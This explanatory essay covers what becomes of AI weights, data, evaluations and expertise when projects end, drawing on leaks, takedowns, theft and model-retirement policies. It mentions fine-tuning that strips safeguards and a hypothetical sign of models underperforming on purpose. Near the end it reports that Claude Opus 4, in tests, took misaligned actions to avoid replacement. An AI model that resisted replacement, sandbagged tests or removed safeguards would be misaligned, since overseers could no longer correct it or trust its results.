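# What happens to AI models, code and expertise when projects end or researchers leave

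## What remains when AI work ends

An artificial intelligence (AI) project can end when a company cancels a model before release or breaks up the team behind it, when a researcher resigns, or when a start-up runs out of money. Most of the work survives. The model's files stay on a server, along with its test results and the code and data used to produce it, and the people who built it take their skills to their next jobs. Most of the rules that might govern what remains depend on a working institution, such as a company with a safety policy, an employer that is party to a confidentiality contract, or an organization that a regulator can contact.

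The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in 2023. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, its team for controlling future AI systems, in 2024, and the chatbot company Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. After events like these, how much anyone can control what is left depends first on whether it is a file, which can be copied perfectly, or a skill, which can hardly be copied at all.

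### Weights

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The model uses them in many layers of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A program sets the weights during training. It gives the model an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models in unusual detail. The team trained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens in the first stage alone.

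That stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Altering a finished model is far cheaper. Fine-tuning, or further training to change what a model does, can adapt it to a hospital's medical notes or remove its refusals to help with weapons. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration expected the cost gap between customising a model and training one to keep widening.

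That spending produces a file. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights and fills 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. An exact copy takes about an hour and forty minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. According to its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* page, the group 42ailab mirrors two compressed versions (81 and 91 gigabytes) of a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on a second platform. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, caps single files at 50 gigabytes. 42ailab declined to split its files because only an identical file lets a user verify the mirror against the original.

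To run a model, a computer needs the weights, a program that arranges them in the right layers, and normally a great deal of fast memory. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Li (2026) tested how little memory would be enough. The model had about 750 billion weights, split into many sub-networks ("experts"). Each of its 40 layers had 384 experts but used only six of them for any one token. Li compressed the weights to 338 gibibytes, left most of them on the disk of a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, and had the program fetch each expert as it was needed. The laptop produced between 0.21 and 0.72 tokens per second, and a 69-token answer in English took about six and a half minutes. The compression discarded some information, and Li did not measure how much this reduced the model's quality. Anyone with the file can therefore run a very large model on a laptop, slowly and imperfectly, but heavy use still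 takes a data centre.

Developers mainly let others use a model by hosting it and accepting customers' requests through an interface, or by offering it as a public download. DeepSeek lists both options for its V4 models. A host can switch a model off, usually after giving notice. The announcement is called *deprecation* and the event *shutdown*, and each has its own date. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days. Neither deprecation nor shutdown means that the model is deleted, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires.

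An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion weights of one very large model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, as reported by Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Publishing weights has "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Afterwards the developer can neither withdraw access nor see what users do, as NTIA noted. Hugging Face and similar sites can take down their own copies, which stops casual users, but people who have already downloaded the file can share it by other means.

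### Code, data and records

A model's weights are the most valuable part of a much larger archive. The K2 Team published nearly all of its archive, providing a rare inventory of what a model project accumulates: 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights at successive points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Most developers, including most that publish weights, keep this kind of material private. If one of them closes, the only copies may be in a storage account that somebody must keep paying for.

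The archive also holds evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous abilities such as helping with a biological weapon. An evaluation consists of questions or tasks, a scoring method, and a record of results. The questions also work on other developers' models. The results may be a later investigator's only evidence of what a particular model could do before anyone added safeguards.

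### Expertise

Much of what model builders know is tacit knowledge, which is unwritten skill that people pass on mainly by working together. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes this knowledge as embodied in the individual and calls solitary trial and error an inefficient substitute for a mentor.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) illustrates this kind of knowledge. While building a small language model, the company's team restarted one run after a trillion tokens and tracked down a subtle bug in the code that splits work among chips. They also found that experiments that looked promising at small scale sometimes failed at large scale. Published papers tend to leave out such episodes. The playbook calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train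 a model like Meta's Llama 3. If that is right, a handful of people may hold the core of a laboratory's skill. A resignation can then cripple the laboratory's work, and the person who left can restart it at a new employer.

Some evidence suggests that tacit knowledge can be copied. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) found that language models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and help pass it to novices. The K2 Team's logs and data pipelines also record much that would normally stay in people's memories. Both approaches need a record of the experts at work, though, and an organisation that is closing is unlikely to start making one.

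### Four endings

The same leftovers end up in different places according to how the work stops.

| Ending | Weights, code and data | Tests and records | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company cancels a project | Stay in company storage, often with nobody in charge of them | Stay, but go out of date | Moves to other work in the same company |
| The company dissolves a team and carries on | Stay with the company | Stay, while the people who could interpret them disperse | Divides between other teams and other employers |
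| An individual leaves | Stay, apart from anything the person copied | Stay | Goes with the person, except what colleagues picked up |
| The company closes | Pass to a buyer or creditors, or remain with a storage provider until payment stops | Share the fate of the storage, with little resale value | Scatters |

It can be surprisingly hard to tell what a cancelled project left behind, even though cancellation looks like the tidiest of these endings. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a study of what withdrawn AI systems leave in the organisations that used them, revisits a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool learned from past hiring to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon gave the project up. A reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Amazon has published no post-mortem, and Frimpong concedes that any claim about whether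 the tool's scores went on shaping recruiters' habits is a guess.

If the weights were published or leaked before the work ended, that can override everything in the table. Developers who publish their weights, or suffer a leak, "will in effect be unable to decommission" the systems that others build with them (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*). An open-weight model remains just as available after its developer goes bankrupt, but nobody is left there to issue a warning or a corrected version. Even a thriving developer cannot make users install a corrected version.

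### Holder, duty, enforcement

For anything left over in these situations, it helps to ask who holds a copy, who has a duty over it, and who can enforce that duty. From here on, a rule *reaches* a piece of work if it binds someone who holds that work and someone else can find out about a breach and act on it. Many rules that seem strong as written fail to meet one of these conditions.

Finding the holders is hard because the search has to include backups, contractors and home computers. A holder's duty may come from a statute, a contract, a licence or a voluntary promise by the company, or there may be no duty at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Responsibility can also lapse when a project ends, even if the company still exists. Frimpong proposes checking whether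 the institution can name, today, a specific party responsible for putting things right. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a decommissioning policy settle in advance who receives concerns about a system and whether that person has the authority to stop it, and that it also cover data retention and possible future investigations.

Voluntary schemes are weakest on enforcement. Under Frimpong's protocol for withdrawing an AI system, an organisation would appoint a responsible officer and document its failures, which Frimpong admits would produce the evidence most likely to be used against it. Frimpong proposes pressure from regulators, or from large customers who write the protocol into their contracts, along with some legal protection for candid disclosure. A company about to close has no future contracts to lose, so pressure from customers would have to take effect earlier.

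A model's size also affects how easily it can be removed. NTIA observed in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal demands to remove them more effective. Li's laptop weakens that argument for a patient individual with a single question. The argument still applies to anyone who wants to serve thousands of users, because the laptop produces less than one token per second and they would have to rent machines from a company that can be sent a legal demand.

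### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory called Tarn, with 40 employees, runs out of money and closes. It has one strong model, which it offered only as a hosted service, and one set of dangerous-ability tests with 600 questions and answers on making a pathogen more harmful. Its researchers also have two unpublished findings. One is a stripping method, a cheap fine-tuning recipe that removes the safeguards from most open-weight models. The other is a warning sign, a pattern in training logs that appears shortly before a model starts to underperform on purpose in tests.

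Tarn's weights are stored in a rented account and in a backup with a second provider. An outside firm that tested the model also has a copy, and an engineer still has a fine-tuned version on a drive they took home and forgot about. The testing firm's contract requires it to delete its copy if Tarn asks, but Tarn has no staff left to make the request. The engineer still has a duty of confidentiality, which whoever takes over Tarn's legal claims could enforce, but they don't know about the drive. Tarn also promised publicly never to release weights without a safety review. That promise doesn't bind a buyer of the weights unless the sale contract includes it.

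The tests are in better shape. Tarn had shared them with two other laboratories under an agreement to keep them secret. Enforcement is weak, but the laboratories have their own reason to comply. If the answers get into the text that developers use for training, future models will score well from memory and the tests will stop being a useful measure. This incentive does not protect the copies that former Tarn staff hold, and the answer key is hazardous in itself.

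The findings remain mostly in people's memories. Three researchers know the stripping method, which is short enough to explain in a paragraph. Their contracts forbid them to share it, but a breach would be almost impossible to detect. Five people know the warning sign, but they would need the checkpoints and logs to convince anyone else. Those files are in the storage account, which all five lost access to on their last day.

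When an institution ends, its useful safety work can be lost while hazardous material keeps circulating. Other developers may spend years missing a warning sign that five people already knew about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks from released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. It calls for tools to trace harmful models in the wild, since prevention alone will not be enough.

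Deleting Tarn's storage account would remove only one of several copies of the model and destroy the only proof of the warning sign. Publishing the archive would preserve that proof but reveal the answer key. The sensible course is to sort the material item by item, but that requires someone who knows what each folder contains. The official winding up the company does not know, and the 40 people who do know have no access, are not being paid and, in most cases, have no duty to help.

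## Leaked weights and attempts to recall them

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for a copy if they accepted a licence that barred commercial use. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the complete set a week later. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) quotes Vice's description of the event as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

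Meta's controls on access seem to have been loose. Reddit users reported that the company granted access after asking few questions, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak*. The programmer shawwn, who ran the llama-dl repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, told The Verge on 6 March that the copy there came from Facebook, not 4chan. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the copies.

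By then Meta had sent takedown notices, which are demands that a website remove a file, to GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March, named only llama-dl, but the contractor added that most of its forks, the copies that other users make under their own accounts, also appeared to infringe. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Because llama-dl was a small program that fetched the weights from somewhere else, removing it made them less convenient to download but did not remove the weights themselves.

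People had already built a good deal on those files. One user ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip, and the computer scientist Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. A software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, turned the same version into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega maintained that his copy was a legitimate download, not a leaked one. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca, but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rights while bad actors used the leaked files anyway.

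### The arithmetic of copying

The size of a model file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each weight takes. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes. Users can shrink a model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. At four bits per weight, which allows 16 values, the smallest LLaMA model takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Real files are slightly larger because they also store the scaling factors that turn the rounded values back into usable numbers.

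| Weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Time to copy the 4-bit file at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 52 seconds |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB | 2 minutes 12 seconds |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB | 4 minutes 20 seconds |

Transferring the full 130 gigabytes at the same speed takes a little over 17 minutes. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person every 17 minutes, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, or just under three hours. Most people have slower connections and many never share anything, but the torrent had appeared about two and a half weeks before Meta's notice reached GitHub.

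A model's large size offers only modest protection against copying. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and take about three hours to copy.

### NovelAI and Miqu

At least one commercial model leaked before LLaMA. In October 2022, Anlatan launched an image generator based on the openly available model Stable Diffusion on its NovelAI service. Hackers stole the generator's model file and released it, according to *NovelAI Mirror*, a Hugging Face page that was labelled as a mirror of the service and was still online in April 2025.

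Anlatan tried to get the copies removed one site at a time. On 30 November 2022 it complained to GitHub that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code for the second time (Anlatan 2022). The user's repository linked to the leaked software and included some of Anlatan's server code. Anlatan also had to find and list 23 forks. Sixteen had "NovelAI" in their names and the other seven had "ImageAI". The original repository also had "ImageAI" in its name by then, apparently because its owner had renamed it.

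The French company Mistral took the opposite course in early 2024, when its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, didn't ask for a leaked model to be removed. A user called "Miqu Dev" had posted the model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mensch confirmed that it was a compressed and watermarked version of one of Mistral's older models, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On the model's Hugging Face page, in a thread titled *Might consider attribution*, he joked that the poster should credit Mistral.

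Their businesses probably explain much of the difference. NovelAI charged for the model that had leaked, so each free copy could lose it a customer. Mistral had newer models to sell and a following among open-source developers, several of whom used the thread to thank the company or ask for the uncompressed original. One commenter, furious with these developers, called the model stolen and said another company would have sent takedown notices and perhaps sued. Meta's response fell between the two. It sent notices for LLaMA, but in July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted the licence. Mistral had built Miqu by retraining Llama 2.

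### How a takedown notice works

Takedown notices in the United States are based on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when the copyright owner complains. The owner or an agent must identify the work and the location of the copy, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swear that they have authority to act. The website doesn't have to decide whether the complaint is correct. If the user sends a counter-notice, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

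GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* normally requires copyright owners to identify each infringing fork separately, as Anlatan did. If a network has more than 100 repositories and the owner alleges that all or most of them infringe, GitHub will act against the whole network, as it did for Meta. This saves time but can remove material that doesn't infringe. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, and users copied them across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). GitHub then took down about 8,100 repositories in response to Anthropic's notice, including legitimate forks of code that Anthropic had itself published, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). Anthropic said the extra removals were accidental.

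When a model is shared over BitTorrent, there is no website to which the owner can send a removal request. Pieces of the file sit on the computers of everyone sharing it, and the owner would have to identify and pursue those people individually. NTIA described BitTorrent as a system designed to evade control by any one party, and noted that Mistral had used it to publish a model on purpose. Getting a model removed from a foreign website is a little easier because many countries have their own removal procedures, but the owner has to work through them one by one, and some hosts ignore complaints.

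A website can block repeat uploads of a leaked model by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, but this misses altered copies because changing even one weight produces a new hash. Quantising or fine-tuning a model changes nearly all the weights. Within days of the Miqu leak, users had converted the compressed weights back to 16 bits several times, which made the model easier to train further but did not restore the detail lost in compression. One user asked whether compression had removed Mistral's watermark. A watermark may help a company trace a leak to a particular customer, but it does not prevent further copying.

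After a model has been changed enough, people disagree about where it came from. In a Hugging Face thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), a user cited a complaint that Anlatan had sent to Google in November 2022 as a reason to suspect a popular later image model. Others dismissed the post as spam. Changes can also make leaked code harder to recall. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, a programmer used AI tools to rewrite the leaked Claude Code in other programming languages, and that version stayed available despite the takedowns.

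A takedown notice must also come from someone who can swear that they have authority to act for the owner. Suppose the weights of Tarn, the invented laboratory, appeared on a public website a week after it closed. Its former engineers might recognise the file, but they could not swear to that authority. The official winding up the company could, but someone would first have to tell them about the file, and they would have to think the work worth paying for.

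### Does copyright cover weights?

Takedown notices depend on someone owning a copyright, and the law is unsettled on whether weights can be copyrighted. US copyright protects original expression by a human author, a requirement that a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Weights are billions of numbers that a program adjusts during training to reduce an error, and nobody chooses them individually. The cost of training doesn't establish a copyright, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone is not enough. Copyright also excludes methods and systems, and one could argue that weights are closer to a machine part than to a text.

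Developers can answer that people choose the training data, design the model and decide which of many training runs to keep. They can also point out that copyright covers the machine-readable code a compiler generates, even though no person wrote that code. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while weights are not translated from any such text. The argument is also risky for developers, because if weights do contain protected expression, writers whose books and articles were used in training may say that the expression is theirs.

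The European Union has a separate right that rewards investment in databases, but it may not cover weights. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the right counts investment in gathering existing data, not in creating new data, and weights look more like new data.

In its takedown notice, Meta claimed to be the "copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA, and 403 repositories went offline without any court considering whether the claim was true. A counter-notice might have forced Meta to choose between suing and letting the material return. A developer that doubts its copyright has good reason to avoid that choice, so notices work best against people who don't contest them.

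Trade secret law does not depend on authorship. It can protect any valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, advises companies to list the models, evaluation sets and other assets they regard as secret before anything leaks, because courts increasingly expect a reasonably specific description. A company can sue the person who leaked the secret, and sometimes people who knew they were receiving stolen material, but it will struggle to claim secrecy for a file that thousands of strangers hold. The company's own earlier conduct also matters. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mensch's statement that Mistral had "distributed quite openly" the model known as Miqu, which a defendant could use to argue that the company had not kept it secret.

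A licence binds even fewer people. Meta could hold the approved researchers to the terms they had accepted, but people who downloaded the weights from the torrent had not agreed to any.

### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

No leak of a complete leading model comparable to LLaMA's appears to have been confirmed in 2025 or 2026. The clearest confirmed theft of weights in those years was a smaller one at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals broke in twice in October 2026. In the second attack, they got into an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks's development machines. According to the company's bulletin of 9 November, summarised in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the intruders accessed unfinished model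 weights belonging to a few customers, parts of datasets and some access keys. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data.

Those customers' weights were held by a supplier's supplier, which some of them may never have heard of. The software company Notion, another Fireworks customer, disconnected its systems and deleted all its data there after Fireworks told it of the incident on 2 November. Deleting the data protects it from later break-ins but doesn't recover any copies already taken.

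A rival can also copy much of what a model does without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale to models including Claude and GPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces new weights, so the original developer has no stolen file to identify in a takedown notice.

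### Do leaked models become obsolete?

A common reply to worries about leaks is that AI improves so fast that a stolen model is soon worth little. This is largely right. There is little reason to use the original LLaMA in 2026, when far better models are free to download. Suppose thieves publish a laboratory's best model, and eight months later another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. The theft has given the public those abilities eight months early, but once the second model is out, destroying every stolen copy would achieve almost nothing.

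The length of that gap therefore matters, and NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government track it. A leaked model described as old is not necessarily harmless. Mensch called Miqu old, but Mistral had finished pre-training it only about four months before the leak, and in most of users' early tests it matched or beat the best model the company had published.

The argument is also weaker than it seems, because a leaked model keeps all its abilities as it falls behind newer ones, and more people become able to use it. Frettoli argues in a short forum post that running and adapting old models keeps getting cheaper, so some will reach groups that could not have exploited them at release. Frettoli imagines states that are "compute-poor but model-rich".

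The post includes no data, but the history of hardware gives its claim some support. When LLaMA leaked, The Decoder judged that the largest versions were beyond the means of the average hobbyist. In 2026, Li ran a model with more than eleven times as many weights on a laptop, although it ran very slowly.

A leaked model's obsolescence reduces some kinds of misuse more than others. An old model that can find flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers as better models find the same flaws first and developers fix them. Other misuse requires only a fixed level of skill. Blumenthal and Hawley complained that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. A note good enough to fool a parent in 2023 would probably still do so today. Instructions for making a pathogen more harmful would stay useful for longer, because biological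 vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software flaws can.

The passage of time is a fairly good reason not to spend money hunting down copies of LLaMA. But a theft adds the most in the early months, so the same reasoning gives little support for relaxing security around a model that is well ahead of anything public.

### Evidence on added risk

In 2024, NTIA considered the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, or to rule them out for the future. It also warned that proof of serious danger might come only after someone had developed or released a model capable of causing it.

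Unguarded models have since become much easier to document. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards and share the result. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said that open-weight models were becoming almost as good as the leading ones and were available to anyone "regardless of intent". Kurtz sells protection against such attacks, but the gap is narrowing. Researchers also told CBS News that China's open-weight models were helping it catch up with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

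The number of unguarded models uploaded does not measure the number of attacks, because many people download them for fiction, security testing or curiosity. The same person may also upload dozens of slight variations.

The behaviour of criminals in 2026 gives a more mixed picture. The Fireworks intruders were part of a wider trend called LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it. Greig cites Google investigators who saw more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. If free weights on a home computer were enough for these buyers, there would be little market for stolen access. Many evidently want better models, more computing power or both, which suggests that the most harmful uses of a leaked model may require chips as well as the weights.

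This evidence is biased toward hosted models, however, because their misuse is easier to detect. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and report it, and a victim of LLMjacking eventually gets the bill. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine leaves no record with the developer, and investigators who find a fraudulent letter or a piece of malware often can't tell which model wrote it. The shortage of confirmed cases involving open weights is therefore only weak evidence that the added risk is small.

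## Models, code and test sets after a project is closed

When a project closes, a developer that still controls the model's weights can keep them, delete them, publish them or stop looking after them. The last option is the easiest, because even deletion requires someone to find every copy. The developer can do little about weights that have already leaked.

### Promises to keep old weights

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all the models it has released and any later ones it uses significantly inside the company. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons. In tests, some Claude models have misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic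 calls the most speculative reason. Anthropic also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to store the transcript with the weights, but it does not promise to act on the answers.

The promise holds for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". If Anthropic became insolvent, a court could allow someone to buy its weights as assets. The promise doesn't cover a model that Anthropic cancels before release, unless staff had already made significant use of it. It also doesn't mention training data or intermediate checkpoints.

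Storing a model costs far less than running it for users. Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models in service grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available. Paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company also agreed to publish weekly essays by the model for at least three months. It did not commit to doing the same for every later model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a retirement notice of 23 November 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was then a year old.

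OpenAI publishes rules on how much notice it gives before shutting down a model, but they do not mention weights. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so OpenAI must keep at least some retired weights for a while. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes a May 2025 social media post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on "a special hard drive" for historians. The post was only about that model. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the company would preserve or delete the weights of a later model, GPT-4o.

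Google Cloud's policy for Gemini products likewise concerns how long customers can use a discontinued feature. In *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, an independent developer asked the company to publish the weights of Gemini 2.5 under a research licence when it retired the model. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have made a general promise like Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's promise went further than anything he had seen at other laboratories.

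In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year, according to Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. The download was about 500 gigabytes in 42 files, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. Publishing a model protects it against its developer's collapse better than a promise to preserve it would, but xAI can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

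### Proving that the file still exists

Nobody outside Anthropic can check that it is keeping its promise, and a laboratory could delete an old model without anyone noticing. One proposal would borrow a method called *proof of retrievability*, which cryptographers developed so that customers could check whether a storage company still had their files. It would work roughly like this:

1. When the laboratory archives a model, it divides the file into blocks and publishes a fingerprint computed from all of them.
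2. At regular intervals, a random number that the laboratory cannot predict selects a few hundred blocks.
3. The laboratory computes a short answer from those blocks, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint. With suitable cryptography, the answer reveals nothing about the weights.

Checking a few hundred randomly chosen blocks is enough to expose a fairly small loss. If 1% of the blocks were missing, the chance that 460 random choices would all land on intact blocks would be 0.99 to the power of 460, or just under 1%. The laboratory would also store redundant data, from which it could rebuild losses too small for the check to catch.

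According to the proposal, storing a model of several terabytes would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is 0.01% of the training cost. The estimate covers only storage. Someone would also have to guard the archive and, to run the model in the 2050s, find or emulate the software and chips of the 2020s.

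A laboratory could cheat by registering and storing a file full of zeros, so an outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the registered file was the model customers were using. The proofs also don't oblige the laboratory to keep the file, but they would let outsiders detect a broken promise to keep it, which they cannot do now.

### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model the same day, with no deprecation period (Willison, 2025). After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates demand because free users could not choose it.

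Business customers could use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users tried to build substitutes. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down the last versions available to developers. It gave three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models.

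*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studies the protests that followed. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted on the social network X from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu defined a set of categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into them. The model classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyse.

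About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason, found in 37% of the posts that gave one, was trust in the model or an established relationship with it. The model's style and the quality of its answers came next (31%), followed by users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%). A post could count in two categories.

Nearly half the posts (27,560) contained a specific demand. In 46% of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. Only 976, or 3.5%, included a request for long-term preservation or a way to run GPT-4o independently. Most of the protesters wanted a working service, so a promise to store the weights would probably have done little to satisfy them.

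The hashtag attracted people who already supported the cause, and the average account posted about ten times, so the study can't show what ordinary users thought. The sorting is also provisional. Wu has checked only the reasons, using 200 posts, five AI models and one human researcher. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons. Nobody has yet checked the demands this way, so the figure of 976 could change.

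### Are old models worth keeping?

Wu's study is itself a reason to preserve models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, and after that nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the original sorting. Other researchers face the same problem whenever they study a hosted model or use one as a research tool. They can repeat the experiment on the model's successor, but if the result differs, they won't know whether the first finding was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

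A model can change while keeping the same name. The last fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI gave developers dates from November 2024, and the version that ChatGPT users knew in 2025 had changed since then. OpenAI withdrew the later version from developers in February 2026 and has not offered a fixed copy of it. A researcher who wanted to study the version the protesters missed would need a file that only OpenAI could have.

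Old models can also be evidence. Inquiries tend to come late, as they did in a Dutch scandal that Frimpong describes. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning system to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee reported in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. An investigator in a similar case today might need the exact weights, and the instructions and settings the operator used, to find out why a system produced a particular answer.

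Anthropic's safety argument for promising to keep model weights concerns how models behave when they expect to be replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it took misaligned actions when the test left it no other option. A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to do this, if it believes the promise. Public proof that the weights still exist might make the promise easier to believe. Anthropic reports no experiment on whether the promise has changed any model's behaviour.

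The welfare argument is the most disputed. A sceptic on Mowshowitz's blog called current language models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers", copied and killed off a billion times a day. Using a model does not change its weights, so if ending a conversation does no harm, it is hard to see why retirement would. Another commenter compared models with people who have severe amnesia, but was agnostic about whether models have experiences. If they do, those experiences would presumably occur while the model was running, so a stored file would have none. Preserving the file only leaves open the option of running the model again.

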